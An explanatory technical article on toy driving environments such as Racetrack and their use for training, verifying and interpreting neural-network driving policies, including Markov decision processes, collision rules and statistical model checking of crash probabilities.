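# Toy driving environments for interpreting and verifying neural networks

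## What a toy driving environment is for

A toy driving environment is a small simulated road on which a neural network drives a car. Researchers know every state the car can be in, every rule of motion, and every source of chance. A widely used example is Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game, in which a car on a grid must reach a goal without hitting a wall. Researchers use such environments to compare networks and training methods, and to find out how much they can prove about a network's driving.

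According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a neural network proposes each trajectory of its driverless robotaxis, and a separate safety system, which also uses AI, checks the proposal against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo added the safety system because it considers a network that turns camera pixels directly into steering commands a black box, whose decisions engineers struggle to trace. Checking proposals limits the damage a bad one can do, but it doesn't show why the network makes bad proposals. Researchers can study that question in a toy driving environment.

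### One network, one car

In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) trained networks for Racetrack that are small enough to describe completely. Each network takes 15 whole numbers as input: the car's position (two numbers), its velocity (two), the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, the horizontal and vertical differences to the goal, and the total distance to the goal along the grid. It has two hidden layers of 64 units each and outputs nine numbers, one for each acceleration the car can choose.

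Such a network is feed-forward, meaning that numbers pass through the layers once, in order. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant of its own, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to the sum. This function, $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without it, the stacked layers would only compute weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant. With it, the network divides the space of possible inputs into many regions and computes a different linear formula in each. A network of this shape has 5,769 weights and constants, all set by training. Even with all of them printed out, nobody can tell by reading them whether the car will hit the wall.

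If the car always takes the acceleration with the highest output, the network is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. A policy can choose the right action in almost every state and still perform badly. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) illustrates this with Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid of ice with holes in it. A learned policy might match an expert's in every state except one, where it steps into a hole. Its accuracy would be nearly perfect, but if that state were on the usual route, most games would end in the hole.

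A drive can also fail even though no single decision looks bad. The network and car form a closed loop, in which each action changes the network's next input. A slightly wrong action takes the car to a state slightly unlike those in the training data, where the next action is likely to be a little worse. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, measured how much this matters for full-scale driving models at road junctions. When four leading models produced single four-second plans from recorded driving, 86–95% of their plans for turns succeeded. When the same models drove by themselves in photorealistic simulations, they passed only 9–68% of the turns. The two tests used different turns, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the second test had the more lenient pass rule. Rotating the car by only 4° at the junction entry, toward whichever side a model handled worse, made each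 model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed.

Scores for single plans carry some information about whole drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for the two kinds of test. Across seven planners, the distance between the plan and a human driver's path had no significant relation to the quality of whole drives. A score that also counts collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as whole drives did (a rank correlation of 0.90). The sample is small, though, and one very cautious planner came third on plans but fifth on drives, where slow driving loses points.

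### Choice, chance and reward

To reason about whole drives, researchers need a model of what happens after each action, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting state $s_0$ and a function $T$ that gives, for each state $s$ and each action $a$ available there, the probability of every possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

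In Racetrack, the state is essentially the car's position and velocity. Transitions are random because an action sometimes has no effect, as on a slippery road. If the car is moving two cells to the right per step and the policy picks one unit of upward acceleration, the velocity becomes (2, 1) with probability 0.8 and stays at (2, 0) with probability 0.2, at the noise level Gros and colleagues normally use.

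An MDP alone doesn't determine the probability of a crash, because it doesn't specify which actions the car takes. Fixing a policy $\pi$ turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which the state after $s$ follows the distribution $T(s, \pi(s))$ and every state has a single crash probability. That probability is 1 once the car has crashed and 0 once it has safely reached the goal. In every other state, it is the average of the crash probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. When two networks drive in the same MDP, any difference between their Markov chains comes from the networks, since the road and the noise are identical.

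Training raises a different quantity, the return. From time $t$ on, it is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t-1} R_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the reward at step $k$, the upper limit $T$ is the last step of the run (not the transition function above), and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Gros and colleagues set the reward at 100 for reaching the goal and somewhere between −50 and −20 for a crash, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A car that reaches the goal in ten steps thus collects a return of about 91, and one that needs thirty steps collects about 75. They picked these values because training worked well with them. With heavier crash penalties the policies learned to stand still or go round in circles, and with lighter ones they learned to crash quickly. So a high return is no certificate of safety, and anyone who wants the crash probability has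 to measure it separately.

They raised the return with deep Q-learning. A Q-value, $Q(s, a)$, is the return expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Classical Q-learning keeps a table with an entry for every state-action pair. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a network that estimates the Q-values of all actions in a state at once, which is why the Racetrack network has nine outputs. During training the current network controls the car, usually with some random actions mixed in so that the runs cover more of the track. Suppose action $a$ takes the car from $s$ to $s'$ and earns reward $R$. Then $R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, is a better-informed estimate of $Q(s, a)$ than the old one, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to it. Over thousands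 of runs the value of the goal spreads backwards along the track. But all states share the same weights, so a correction for one corner also changes the outputs at other corners, and good average performance does not guarantee good performance in any particular state.

### Testing, verification and interpretation

When the trained car heads for a wall at three cells per step, a tester lets it drive and records whether it crashes, on one run or on a thousand. Someone verifying the network wants to know whether the car can crash on any run from a given set of starting states. Someone interpreting the network wants to know what inside it produces the decision to brake, for instance whether it responds to the distance to the wall or has just learned to brake in that part of the map.

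Testing and verification differ in how much they cover. A test checks a particular input, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) puts it, while a proof covers every input in a specified region. Researchers usually pose verification as a yes-or-no problem. They write down a condition on the inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and a program either finds an input that satisfies both or shows that none exists. (Statistical methods lie in between: deep statistical model checking runs the network many times and estimates the crash probability with a stated error and confidence.)

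Verification can concern one decision or a whole drive. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. Verifying one step means showing that "forward" is never the preferred action, even if the sensor readings are off by a bounded amount. Verifying many steps means showing that no run from the starting states ever reaches a collision. The first result does not imply the second, since a policy that withstands small disturbances at every step can still drift into danger over a long run. Tools for one-step proofs are more mature, partly because they need no model of the surroundings. Proofs about whole drives do need one, and the computation they require grows quickly with the length of the drive. A toy environment provides an exact, small model, which is a large part of its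 appeal to people who write verification tools.

Interpretation and verification are separate tasks, although each can help the other. A convincing explanation of why the car brakes doesn't limit how often it could crash, and a proof that it never hits the wall need not include such an explanation. But policies that are easier to read may also be easier to check. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) reports that verification time fell steeply as policies became smaller and faster to run, its proxies for interpretability. However, the properties it verified were randomly generated, because nobody knows how to write a set of queries that covers every risk.

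### The "lab conditions" proposal

*Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions* (Baier, Christakis and colleagues, 2020) proposed Racetrack as a common laboratory for all this work. The paper splits automated driving into three stages: perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, prediction estimates what other road users intend and how risky the situation is, and decision plans the trajectory and controls the car. Racetrack models only the decision stage.

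They argue that driving already has the form of an MDP at the point where prediction ends and decision-making begins, with probabilities that come from the risk assessment. This MDP is far too large to write down, so they make time, space and speed discrete, replace nonlinear relations with linear ones, and drop irrelevant details such as the temperature of the fuel in the tank. The basic version also leaves out traffic, weather and fuel use, and gives the network a complete view of the track from above. They concede that the result is "arguably very far away from the true challenges of automated driving."

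Toy driving environments have four claimed advantages. The first is a shared formal model. A track and a noise level define a Markov decision process, and according to the project's page *Racetrack Variants*, every version comes in JANI, a modelling language that most current model checkers (programs that check a model against a formal property) can read. One group can therefore train a network and another can analyse it on the same model.

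Racetrack also scales easily. Gros and colleagues enlarge a track by replacing every cell with a square block of cells, so a 30 by 33 map becomes 90 by 99. This gives verification tools many more states to handle, but it doesn't present the network with new kinds of situations, because the corners keep the same shape.

The most important claim is that the environment can be extended naturally toward realistic driving. Baier and colleagues want to undo their simplifications one at a time, adding resource use, road and weather conditions, traffic, finer grids, continuous motion, the driver's own point of view and incomplete information. They had begun on the first three in 2020, and CPEC's *Racetrack*, a later page from the research programme behind the testbed, lists continuous motion, planes and drones among the additions. The driver's point of view and incomplete information are harder to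 add because they bring back perception, which the proposal removed. In the Racetrack experiments, the network receives the model's state directly. A network that works from camera images would need a further link between states and images, which Gros and colleagues leave to future work. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering has no point where perception ends and decision-making begins, so perception cannot be removed in the same way.

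The environment's last advantage is its shared tools, which let anyone generate tracks, train networks on them, run the analyses and look at the resulting trajectories on the project's website.

These are reasons to expect orderly experiments. The remaining questions are whether such a testbed permits fair comparison, what it reveals, and what carries over to real vehicles.

A shared model makes comparisons much fairer, since every network faces the same walls and the same noise. But fairness also depends on who chose the starting positions and the noise level, and the studies in the 2020 proposal come largely from the people who built the testbed. The environment also has to show researchers something that the training figures do not. Gros and colleagues report encouraging evidence that it can. Some of their networks were highly unsafe, although the standard measures of learning performance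 did not show it.

Transfer to real vehicles is the hardest of the three to establish. Waymo maintains that nothing replaces miles driven without a human in the car, though it has an interest in that view because it has driven over 200 million of them. Performance can drop even between simulators. In the junction tests by Gao and colleagues, five models passed on average 64% of the turns in the simulator on which their developers had trained them or reported results, and 36% in the other two. All three simulators reconstruct real roads from recorded drives, and they differ from each other much less than Racetrack differs from a real road.

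## Building the environment and choosing what to leave out

Racetrack began as a game for two or more people with pencils and squared paper. Martin Gardner described it in *Scientific American* in January 1973, after a computer scientist brought it back from a trip to Switzerland. On each turn a player repeats the previous move or changes it by at most one square horizontally and one vertically. A fast car therefore needs several turns to slow down, and a player who brakes too late for a bend runs off the track.

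*Learning to Act Using Real-Time Dynamic Programming* (Barto, Bradtke and Singh, 1995) turned the game Racetrack into a test problem for planning algorithms, with a single car whose actions sometimes fail. The paper's algorithm makes trial runs and updates its value estimates only for the states it visits, whereas the standard method, value iteration, updates every state on every pass. Racetrack shows the difference clearly because most combinations of position and speed never occur on a good drive.

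### The rules

A state consists of the car's position $(x, y)$ on the grid and its velocity $(d_x, d_y)$ in cells per step. At each step the policy picks an acceleration $(a_x, a_y)$. Each component is −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine actions, and all nine are available in every state. The velocity changes first, and the car then moves by the new velocity:

$$d_x' = d_x + a_x, \quad d_y' = d_y + a_y, \qquad x' = x + d_x', \quad y' = y + d_y'.$$

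In the noisy variant, an acceleration can fail, which leaves the velocity unchanged. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) sets the probability of failure at 0.1, half the level that Gros and colleagues normally used in 2022. The noise affects a car only when it tries to brake, accelerate or turn, because a failed "no change" is the same as a successful one.

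Suppose the car is at (4, 10) with velocity (2, −1), and the policy picks (−1, 0) to slow its horizontal motion. If the action works, the velocity becomes (1, −1) and the car lands on (5, 9). If it fails, the velocity stays at (2, −1) and the car lands on (6, 9). From (5, 9), one more successful action ends the horizontal motion and keeps the car in column 5. From (6, 9), the car needs two successful actions and ends its horizontal motion in column 7, so a single failure has moved its stopping point by two columns. In general, a car moving at $v$ cells per step along one axis needs another $v(v-1)/2$ cells to stop, even if every action works. That is 3 cells at speed 3 and 15 at speed 6, so a policy that waits until the wall is close usually brakes too late.

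The car crashes if it leaves the map or if the straight line between its old and new positions crosses a wall. It wins by reaching or crossing the goal line. A crash or a win ends the run, but a fast car may cross the goal line and crash in the same move. In the 2020 version, whichever comes first along the line counts. The 2022 model first tests whether the end point lies on the map. Taken literally, a car that crosses a goal line at the map's edge and lands beyond it has crashed. The scripts that *Racetrack Variants* describes can also require the car to park on the goal line. These rules determine how fast a policy can safely approach the finish.

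In older versions, the run continued after a crash. Bonet and Geffner, in *Solving Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems with RTDP*, report that Barto and colleagues sent a crashed car back to the start. Bonet and Geffner left it where it was and set its velocity to zero. Under either rule a crash only delays the car, so a sensible policy eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, and researchers compare policies by the expected number of steps. Crash probability became a useful measure only once later versions ended the run at a crash.

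The effect of noise also changed. In Bonet and Geffner's transition formula, a failed action leaves the entire state unchanged, so the car pauses for one step. In the later versions, the car keeps moving and may hit a wall. Results reported "on Racetrack" with 10% noise can therefore involve quite different risks in different papers.

### Walls between two cells

A car can move several cells in one step, so the program has to work out which cells lie on its path. The current rule takes the larger of the horizontal and vertical speeds, $n = \max(|d_x'|, |d_y'|)$, places $n$ equally spaced points on the line from the old position to the new one, and rounds each point to the nearest cell. It then checks those cells in order, stopping at the first wall or goal.

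If a car at (4, 10) moves by (1, 3), then $n = 3$ and the points are (4⅓, 11), (4⅔, 12) and (5, 13). The program rounds these to (4, 11), (5, 12) and (5, 13) and looks them up.

The original rule used the horizontal speed alone for $n$. In this example that speed is 1, so the program checked only the end point, (5, 13), and the car could pass through a wall at (5, 12). The two rules agree for a move of (3, 1). A thin wall therefore stopped cars that travelled mostly sideways but let through some that travelled mostly up or down, and turning the map by 90° could change a policy's crash probability. Gros and colleagues replaced the rule because it gave counterintuitive results. The flaw matters more for a learning system than for a human player, because training rewards any route that reaches the goal, including one through a wall. A safety proof based on the old rule could also be correct,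 but it would apply to a car that can sometimes drive through walls.

The newer rule is still an approximation. On a diagonal move from (4, 10) to (5, 11), the program looks up only (5, 11), so the car can slip between walls at (4, 11) and (5, 10), which touch at a corner. On a move of (1, 2) from the same start, the halfway point (4.5, 11) lies on the border of two cells, and the line runs through both, but rounding selects only one. These gaps do little harm if everyone uses the same convention. The JANI files help because they include the collision check as a component of the model, alongside one for the car. Files for different tracks differ only in the array that holds the map.

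### Maps, scale and the standard network

Most studies use three maps: Barto-small (12 by 35 cells), Barto-big (30 by 33) and Ring (45 by 50), which has more than one route to the goal. Ring probably comes from Bonet and Geffner, who write that they added "a third one by us" to the existing tracks, although Gros and colleagues credit all three maps to Barto and colleagues. Bonet and Geffner counted 9,312, 23,881 and 172,216 reachable states on their three tracks. A desktop computer of the time could process the largest in a few minutes.

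Gros and colleagues also enlarged Barto-big by a factor of $N$ in each direction. At $N = 5$ the map has 150 by 165 cells and the model almost 150 million states. (This count is not comparable with Bonet and Geffner's, probably in part because the JANI model also has states in the middle of a step, while the collision check works its way along the path.)

A rough estimate shows why the number grows so fast. The number of cells grows with $N^2$. The car can also go faster on a longer track. With $L$ cells of free road it can reach a speed of about $\sqrt{2L}$, so the top speed on each axis grows with $\sqrt{N}$ and the number of possible velocities grows with $N$. Multiplying cells by velocities gives growth of about $N^3$, or a factor of 125 at $N = 5$.

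Scaling the map also changes the driving. At each step, the car can still increase its speed by only one cell per step, but each cell now covers a fifth of the old distance. From a standing start, the same stretch of road takes about $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2, times as many steps. This is equivalent to shortening the time step, so a failed action lasts for less time. Noise of 20% is therefore milder on the large map than on the small one, and the crash probabilities on the two maps aren't directly comparable.

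The standard network has the same shape at every scale. It has $15 \times 64 + 64 = 1{,}024$ parameters in the first hidden layer, $64 \times 64 + 64 = 4{,}160$ in the second and $64 \times 9 + 9 = 585$ in the output layer, for a total of 5,769. Every neural network trained in the 2020 study had this shape, so that differences in driving would come from the training method.

Four of the 15 inputs, position and velocity, already determine the state. The other eleven are distances to walls and the goal, and on a given map they follow from the position. Gros and colleagues added them because they make learning easier, but they also make verification harder. If a tool lets all 15 inputs vary independently, its analysis will include impossible situations, such as a wall directly to the right of the car where the map has open road. It may then report dangers that cannot occur. To avoid these false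 alarms, the tool has to analyse the network together with the code that computes the distances.

### What it costs to put things back

Gros and colleagues note that Racetrack also has no speed limits or other traffic rules. Baier and colleagues want to add the missing features in a set order, starting with resource use and ending with incomplete information. They don't say how much computation each step would add to exact analysis. In exact analysis, a program builds every state of the model and solves equations over all of them to find the crash probability, or the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve. The added computation depends mainly on what the new feature adds to the state, which differs enormously between features.

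The 2020 extension has three road surfaces, tarmac, sand and ice, each with its own probability that an action fails. Road surface is easy to add because it never changes at a given place, so it changes the probabilities without adding a variable to the state. Speed limits are equally easy to add, since a limit is a fixed property of a cell and the analyst adds a condition that the car has to meet there.

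Fuel adds a variable to the model. With a tank that holds 20 units, every combination of position and velocity can occur at 21 fuel levels, so the model may become 21 times as large. The size of the tank and the type of engine, which limits speed and acceleration, stay the same throughout a run, so each choice produces a separate model of moderate size that researchers can analyse on its own. *Components in Probabilistic Systems* introduced this version to study when a component is suitable for use in a larger system, and an engine or a tank is a natural test case for that question.

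By 2022, Gros and colleagues had changed the order and planned to begin with speed limits and random obstacles. Each obstacle that appears and disappears independently doubles the number of states, so ten of them multiply it by 1,024.

Adding other cars enlarges the state further, because each one has its own position and speed. In 2020, Baier and colleagues were working on a variant called Lanechange, in which the car drives on a road with several lanes. Other vehicles travel in the same direction at different speeds, and the network has to overtake the slow ones without causing an accident. The developers also used fuzzing, a software testing technique that generates many test cases by random variation, to look for traffic situations that are safe in themselves but that the network then makes dangerous.

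Lanechange also replaces the view from above with the driver's own, so the network receives only a certain area in front of, beside and behind the car. A trained network's crash probability can still be calculated exactly if the network has no memory. Its action then depends only on the visible part of the current state, so the model and the network together still form a Markov chain. Comparing the network with the best possible driver is harder. A model checker can compute the best policy directly when the policy has full information, but a fair comparison needs the best policy among those that use only the visible area, which is much more difficult to find.

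### Traffic on random maps

*Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger extension, the ProcGrid Traffic Gym. The car moves as in Racetrack, with nine accelerations, but a generator assembles a new map for every training run from tiles of 9 by 9 cells. There are 16 kinds of tile, one for each of the $2^4$ combinations of open and closed sides: two straights, four turns, four T-junctions, one crossing, four dead ends and one solid block of wall. The generator guarantees a connection from start to goal.

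A simple route-finding program chooses the streets and marks the way with subgoals, as a navigation device would, so the network only has to get through the local traffic safely. Its input is a fixed-size window around the car, so developers can train it on maps of three by three tiles and then use it on larger ones. The standard Racetrack network, by contrast, learns a single map.

The roads have three hazards. Ice can make the car slide in a random direction, sand can bring its velocity to zero, and broken road can damage the tyres, which limits the speed to one cell per step for the rest of the run. The user sets the probability of each. The hazards apply to every cell the car passes through. For instance, if each broken cell has a 10% chance of causing damage, a car that crosses two in one step has a 19% chance of damage. In the simple Racetrack, crossing more cells in a step adds no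 noise.

Other vehicles enter and leave at the open ends of the map, keep to the right-hand lane and turn at random at junctions. In the 2025 study they all moved at a constant speed of one cell per step and so never braked for the network's car, which left the network solely responsible for avoiding collisions. The constant speed also keeps the traffic model small.

Even so, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of cars. If each car can be in any of 100 combinations of cell and heading, five cars have ten billion possible arrangements, not counting the position and velocity of the network's own car. That is too many states to build, and results also become harder to display. On the simple Racetrack, researchers can colour each cell by the crash probability of a car that starts there at rest. With traffic, that probability depends on where all the other cars are, and Gros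 and colleagues say it is very unclear how to extend the older pictures to include them.

On a fixed map, a network has one crash probability for each starting state. When a generator draws a new map for each run, the natural measure is the average crash probability over all the maps it might produce, which changes if the generator adds more ice or junctions. This average is a better guide to driving on unfamiliar roads, but it can be low even if the network nearly always crashes on a particular road layout.

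### Choosing another simulator

An environment with continuous motion no longer has a finite list of states. A racing policy in *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024) receives the car's forward, sideways and turning velocities, four accelerations and the current positions of the steering, throttle and brake. It also receives the coordinates, relative to the car, of 15 points along the edges of the track ahead, covering about five seconds of driving. The problem is still formally a Markov decision process, but no program can go through its states one at a time, so proofs have to work with whole regions of states.

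Highway-env, a collection of small road environments in Python, is convenient for studying traffic under continuous motion. Its tasks include overtaking, merging and crossing a junction. It also includes an environment called Racetrack, which has little in common with the grid game of the same name. Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.racetrack_env* explains that a network has to learn to follow a track and avoid other vehicles. The highway-env documentation lists two versions of this environment. The older one looks for a vehicle's neighbours only on the same segment of road, while the newer one also searches connected lanes. The maintainers keep the older version so that others can reproduce past results, and recommend the newer one for new experiments. Because of this difference, a crash rate from Racetrack is hard to interpret without the version number.

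Camera images make the inputs much larger. In the racing simulator data format of Learn-to-Race's *Racetracks & L2R Datasets*, each moment consists of 30 numbers about the car and its motion plus an image of 384 by 512 pixels in three colours. The image alone contains 589,824 numbers. Connecting all of them to a first layer of 64 units, as in the Racetrack network, would take about 38 million weights. Image networks avoid this by reusing the same weights across the picture, but a verification tool still has to handle all the inputs. It also needs a description of which images can occur in which states, which nobody can write exactly for a real camera.

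The other widely used simulators give up exactness for different reasons. MetaDrive, which Gros and colleagues call MetaDriverse, is the most similar to the ProcGrid Traffic Gym because it also builds its roads from prepared blocks, but its car steers and accelerates continuously. CARLA renders whole towns with weather and simulated sensors. GPUDrive leaves out realistic images and runs many recorded traffic scenes at once on a graphics processor. Simulators for model cars, such as the one-tenth-scale F1TENTH racer, have the advantage that a university laboratory can afford to crash the physical car.

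| Environment | Question it suits | What remains of exact analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | How does a network compare with the best possible policy? | All of it on small maps |
| ProcGrid Traffic Gym | Does a network cope with traffic on unfamiliar maps? | Only small cases with few cars |
| Highway-env | How does a network handle lanes and traffic under continuous motion? | Bounds on regions of states, for simplified models |
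| Model-car simulators | Does a result survive on a physical car? | Bounds, if the equations of motion are simple enough |
| MetaDrive | Does training on many generated roads help on new ones? | Very little; mostly sampled runs |
| CARLA | How does a network drive from cameras and other sensors? | Very little; mostly sampled runs |
| GPUDrive | What does a very large amount of practice in traffic achieve? | Very little; mostly sampled runs |

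Sampling is possible in all of these environments because it only requires running the simulator many times and counting the crashes. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that deep statistical model checking currently needs an executable formal model, and that the existing tool reads JANI. Researchers could apply the same statistics to CARLA or GPUDrive, but they would lose the model checker's figure for the best possible policy. Without it, they couldn't tell whether a network crashed because it was poor or because even the best policy would probably have crashed.

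For sampling, a simulator's speed can matter as much as its realism. If a network crashes once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. A grid world or a fast traffic simulator can finish that many runs in a reasonable time, but a simulator that has to draw every frame would take far longer.

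## Estimating crash and success probabilities from sampled runs

On a large map, calculating a network's crash probability exactly takes too much memory and time. Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) estimates it from sampled runs instead. Gros and colleagues published a first version of the method in 2020 and a much larger study of it in 2022.

### What happens in a run

Training is over before the analysis begins, so the weights no longer change. Gros and colleagues export them to a file and load it, along with the JANI model of the track, into modes, a program for statistical model checking. Each run then goes as follows:

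1. modes puts the car in the chosen starting state.
2. It passes the current state to the network and takes the action with the highest output.
3. If the model allows that action, modes draws the next state at random, using the model's probabilities.
4. If the model does not allow the action, the run enters an extra "stalled" state and stays there.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the car crashes, reaches the goal or stalls, or until 10,000 steps have passed.

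After each run, modes records 1 if the event of interest, such as a crash, occurred and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the estimated probability of the event.

The stalled state exists because an MDP may rule out some actions in some states, and an ordinary network can still choose one of them. Gros and colleagues decided not to have the program substitute the highest-ranked action that the model allows, because choosing an impossible action is itself a fault and they wanted the analysis to count it. The problem never arises in the basic Racetrack, where all nine accelerations are always available, but it could in a variant where, say, an empty tank rules out acceleration.

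When the network chooses every action, modes samples from a Markov chain. It keeps only the current state in memory, however many states the model has. It uses only the network's outputs, so the same procedure works for a network of any architecture or for a handwritten policy.

Gros and colleagues estimate both the crash probability and the goal probability. The two need not add up to 1, because a car that stands still or drives in circles neither crashes nor reaches the goal. A car that starts at rest and never accelerates is certain not to crash, so a low crash probability is weak evidence of good driving unless the goal probability is also high.

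### How many runs are enough

Gros and colleagues asked for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. This means if they repeated the whole analysis many times, at least 95% of the estimates would lie within 0.01 of the true probability.

Let $p$ be the true probability and $\hat p$ the fraction observed in $n$ independent runs. A bound that Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959 limits the chance of overestimating $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more to $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same limit holds for underestimating it. To keep the total chance of a large error below $\delta$, the tester needs $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} \le \delta$, which gives

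$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}445.$$

The number of runs this formula requires does not depend on the size of the map or the network. Halving the error from 0.01 to 0.005 takes four times as many runs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% while keeping the error at 0.01 increases the number only to 26,492.

The Okamoto bound also requires more runs than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of crashes. For the same error and confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs, with the maximum at a probability of one half, where the outcomes vary most. A common approximation for the required number is $1.96^2\,p(1-p)/\varepsilon^2$, which gives about 9,600 runs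 at $p = 0.5$, 3,500 at $p = 0.1$ and 750 at $p = 0.02$.

Checking the interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough can break the interval's guarantee. The textbook 95% interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. If the first ten runs all reach the goal, then $\hat p = 1$, the interval has zero width, and the tester stops and reports certain success. A network with a goal probability of 0.9 produces such a streak 35% of the time. Requiring a minimum number of runs reduces the error but doesn't remove its cause, because the tester still stops when the results happen to give a narrow interval.

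Budde and colleagues found ten tools that could keep sampling runs until they reached a given error. Only two used a provably correct method by default, and both used the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary. Earlier versions of the tool modes used a method that performed correctly in tests but has not been proven correct for probabilities near one half. Gros and colleagues report that the number of runs differed from cell to cell, so they did not use a fixed 18,445 runs, and their 95% confidence level may depend on that unproven method. Newer versions of modes calculate the number of runs in advance from the Clopper-Pearson worst case.

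The confidence level applies to one starting state at a time. If a map has 500 open cells and a tester analyses each at 95% confidence, the guarantee permits 25 wrong estimates on average, and nobody knows which ones they are. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy of dividing the permitted 5% among all the estimates. Each cell gets $\delta = 0.05/500 = 0.0001$, and the Okamoto bound rises to 49,518 runs per cell. With less than three times as many runs, the tester can be 95% confident in the entire map. A slightly sharper correction, valid when the cells have separate runs, saves about 130 runs per cell.

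### Crash maps of three tracks

Gros and colleagues ran one analysis for each open cell of a track, starting the car there at rest, and coloured the cell by the result. For each of the three standard maps, they used the network with the highest return in training and set the noise at 20%.

The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on Barto-small, but it exceeded 0.5 over significant parts of the map on Barto-big and Ring. These networks had the best returns, the measure used in training, so a developer who looked only at returns might have accepted them.

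The crash probability generally rose with distance from the goal, because a car that starts farther away has more corners to survive. A network that crashes with probability 0.16 at each of four corners has a crash probability of about 0.5 when it starts before the first one. A high value near the start therefore doesn't mean that the network drove worst there. To find the faulty corner, an analyst has to look for places where the colour changes sharply along the route or goes against the trend. One such place is the left turn just before the goal in Barto-small, where the crash probability was relatively high even though the car had little of the track left to drive.

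Starting every run at rest keeps the map easy to read but leaves out most states. Barto-big has 990 cells including walls, so its heat map covers fewer than 990 of the model's millions of states. A cell can look safe because the network pulls away from it carefully, even if a car arriving there at four cells per step is certain to hit the wall. The runs pass through some fast states, but only those that the network's own driving leads to. Testing how the network would recover from an unusual speed requires starting runs at that speed.

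The maps are also useful to people who train networks, because they revealed effects of training length and starting positions that were not visible in the learning curves. Gros and colleagues also built TraceVis, which displays DSMC results in three dimensions.

### Telling a poor network from a hard task

For Barto-big, Gros and colleagues also stress-tested a network trained at 20% noise by letting it drive at 50%, as if the road had become much more slippery. Its probability of reaching the goal fell, but the drop alone doesn't show a flaw in the network, because even a perfect driver sometimes crashes at 50% noise.

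A car moving toward a wall at one cell per step, with two free cells ahead, can avoid a crash only by braking. The car moves one cell further each time braking fails, so it crashes if three attempts fail in a row. The probability of this is $0.2^3 = 0.008$ at 20% noise and $0.5^3 = 0.125$ at 50% noise, about sixteen times as high. No policy can lower these probabilities from that position.

To find out what was achievable, Gros and colleagues removed the network and gave the MDP to mcsta, a model checker that calculates the best possible goal probability for every state. It uses value iteration. The program assigns the value 1 to goal states and 0 to all others, and then repeatedly updates every state that is neither a goal nor a crash:

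$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s, a)(s')\, V_i(s').$$

After $i$ rounds, $V_i(s)$ is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the goal from $s$ within $i$ steps. As $i$ grows, it approaches the optimum $V^*(s)$. If the network's own goal probability is $V^\pi(s)$, its chance of failure splits into two parts:

$$1 - V^\pi(s) = \underbrace{1 - V^*(s)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)}_{\text{due to the network}}.$$

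For example, if the best policy succeeds in 80% of runs from some cell and the network succeeds in 55%, then on average 20 of the network's 45 failures per hundred runs were unavoidable and 25 were avoidable. It is impossible to tell which individual crashes were avoidable. The comparison has to use the probability of reaching the goal, because the lowest possible crash probability from rest is always zero.

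The network matched the optimum only near the goal line and fell well short of it elsewhere, so the noise explains some of the failures and the network's driving explains the rest. Gros and colleagues leave it to the analysts to decide whether to relax the test, since even optimal driving is not certain to pass it, or to reject the network and ask for retraining.

However, "due to the network" covers several causes. The optimal policy was calculated for 50% noise, but the network was trained only at 20%. A policy that is optimal at 20% would probably also take too many risks on the more slippery road. Running that policy at 50% noise would show how much of the gap comes from the unfamiliar conditions and how much from poor learning, but the comparison does not include it. The network was also trained to maximise discounted return, which rewards fast driving, whereas the optimal policy ignores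 speed, so part of the gap may come from this difference in objectives.

### What the analysis costs

Gros and colleagues spent 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years of computing, measuring how DSMC's computing requirements grow. They used enlarged versions of Barto-big and networks at different stages of training.

The analysis was quick for poor networks, slow for mediocre ones and quick again for good ones. This follows from the factor $p(1-p)$ in the sample size. A few hundred runs are enough if nearly all of them crash or nearly all succeed, but it takes thousands if half of them crash. Poor networks also tend to crash early, which makes each run short.

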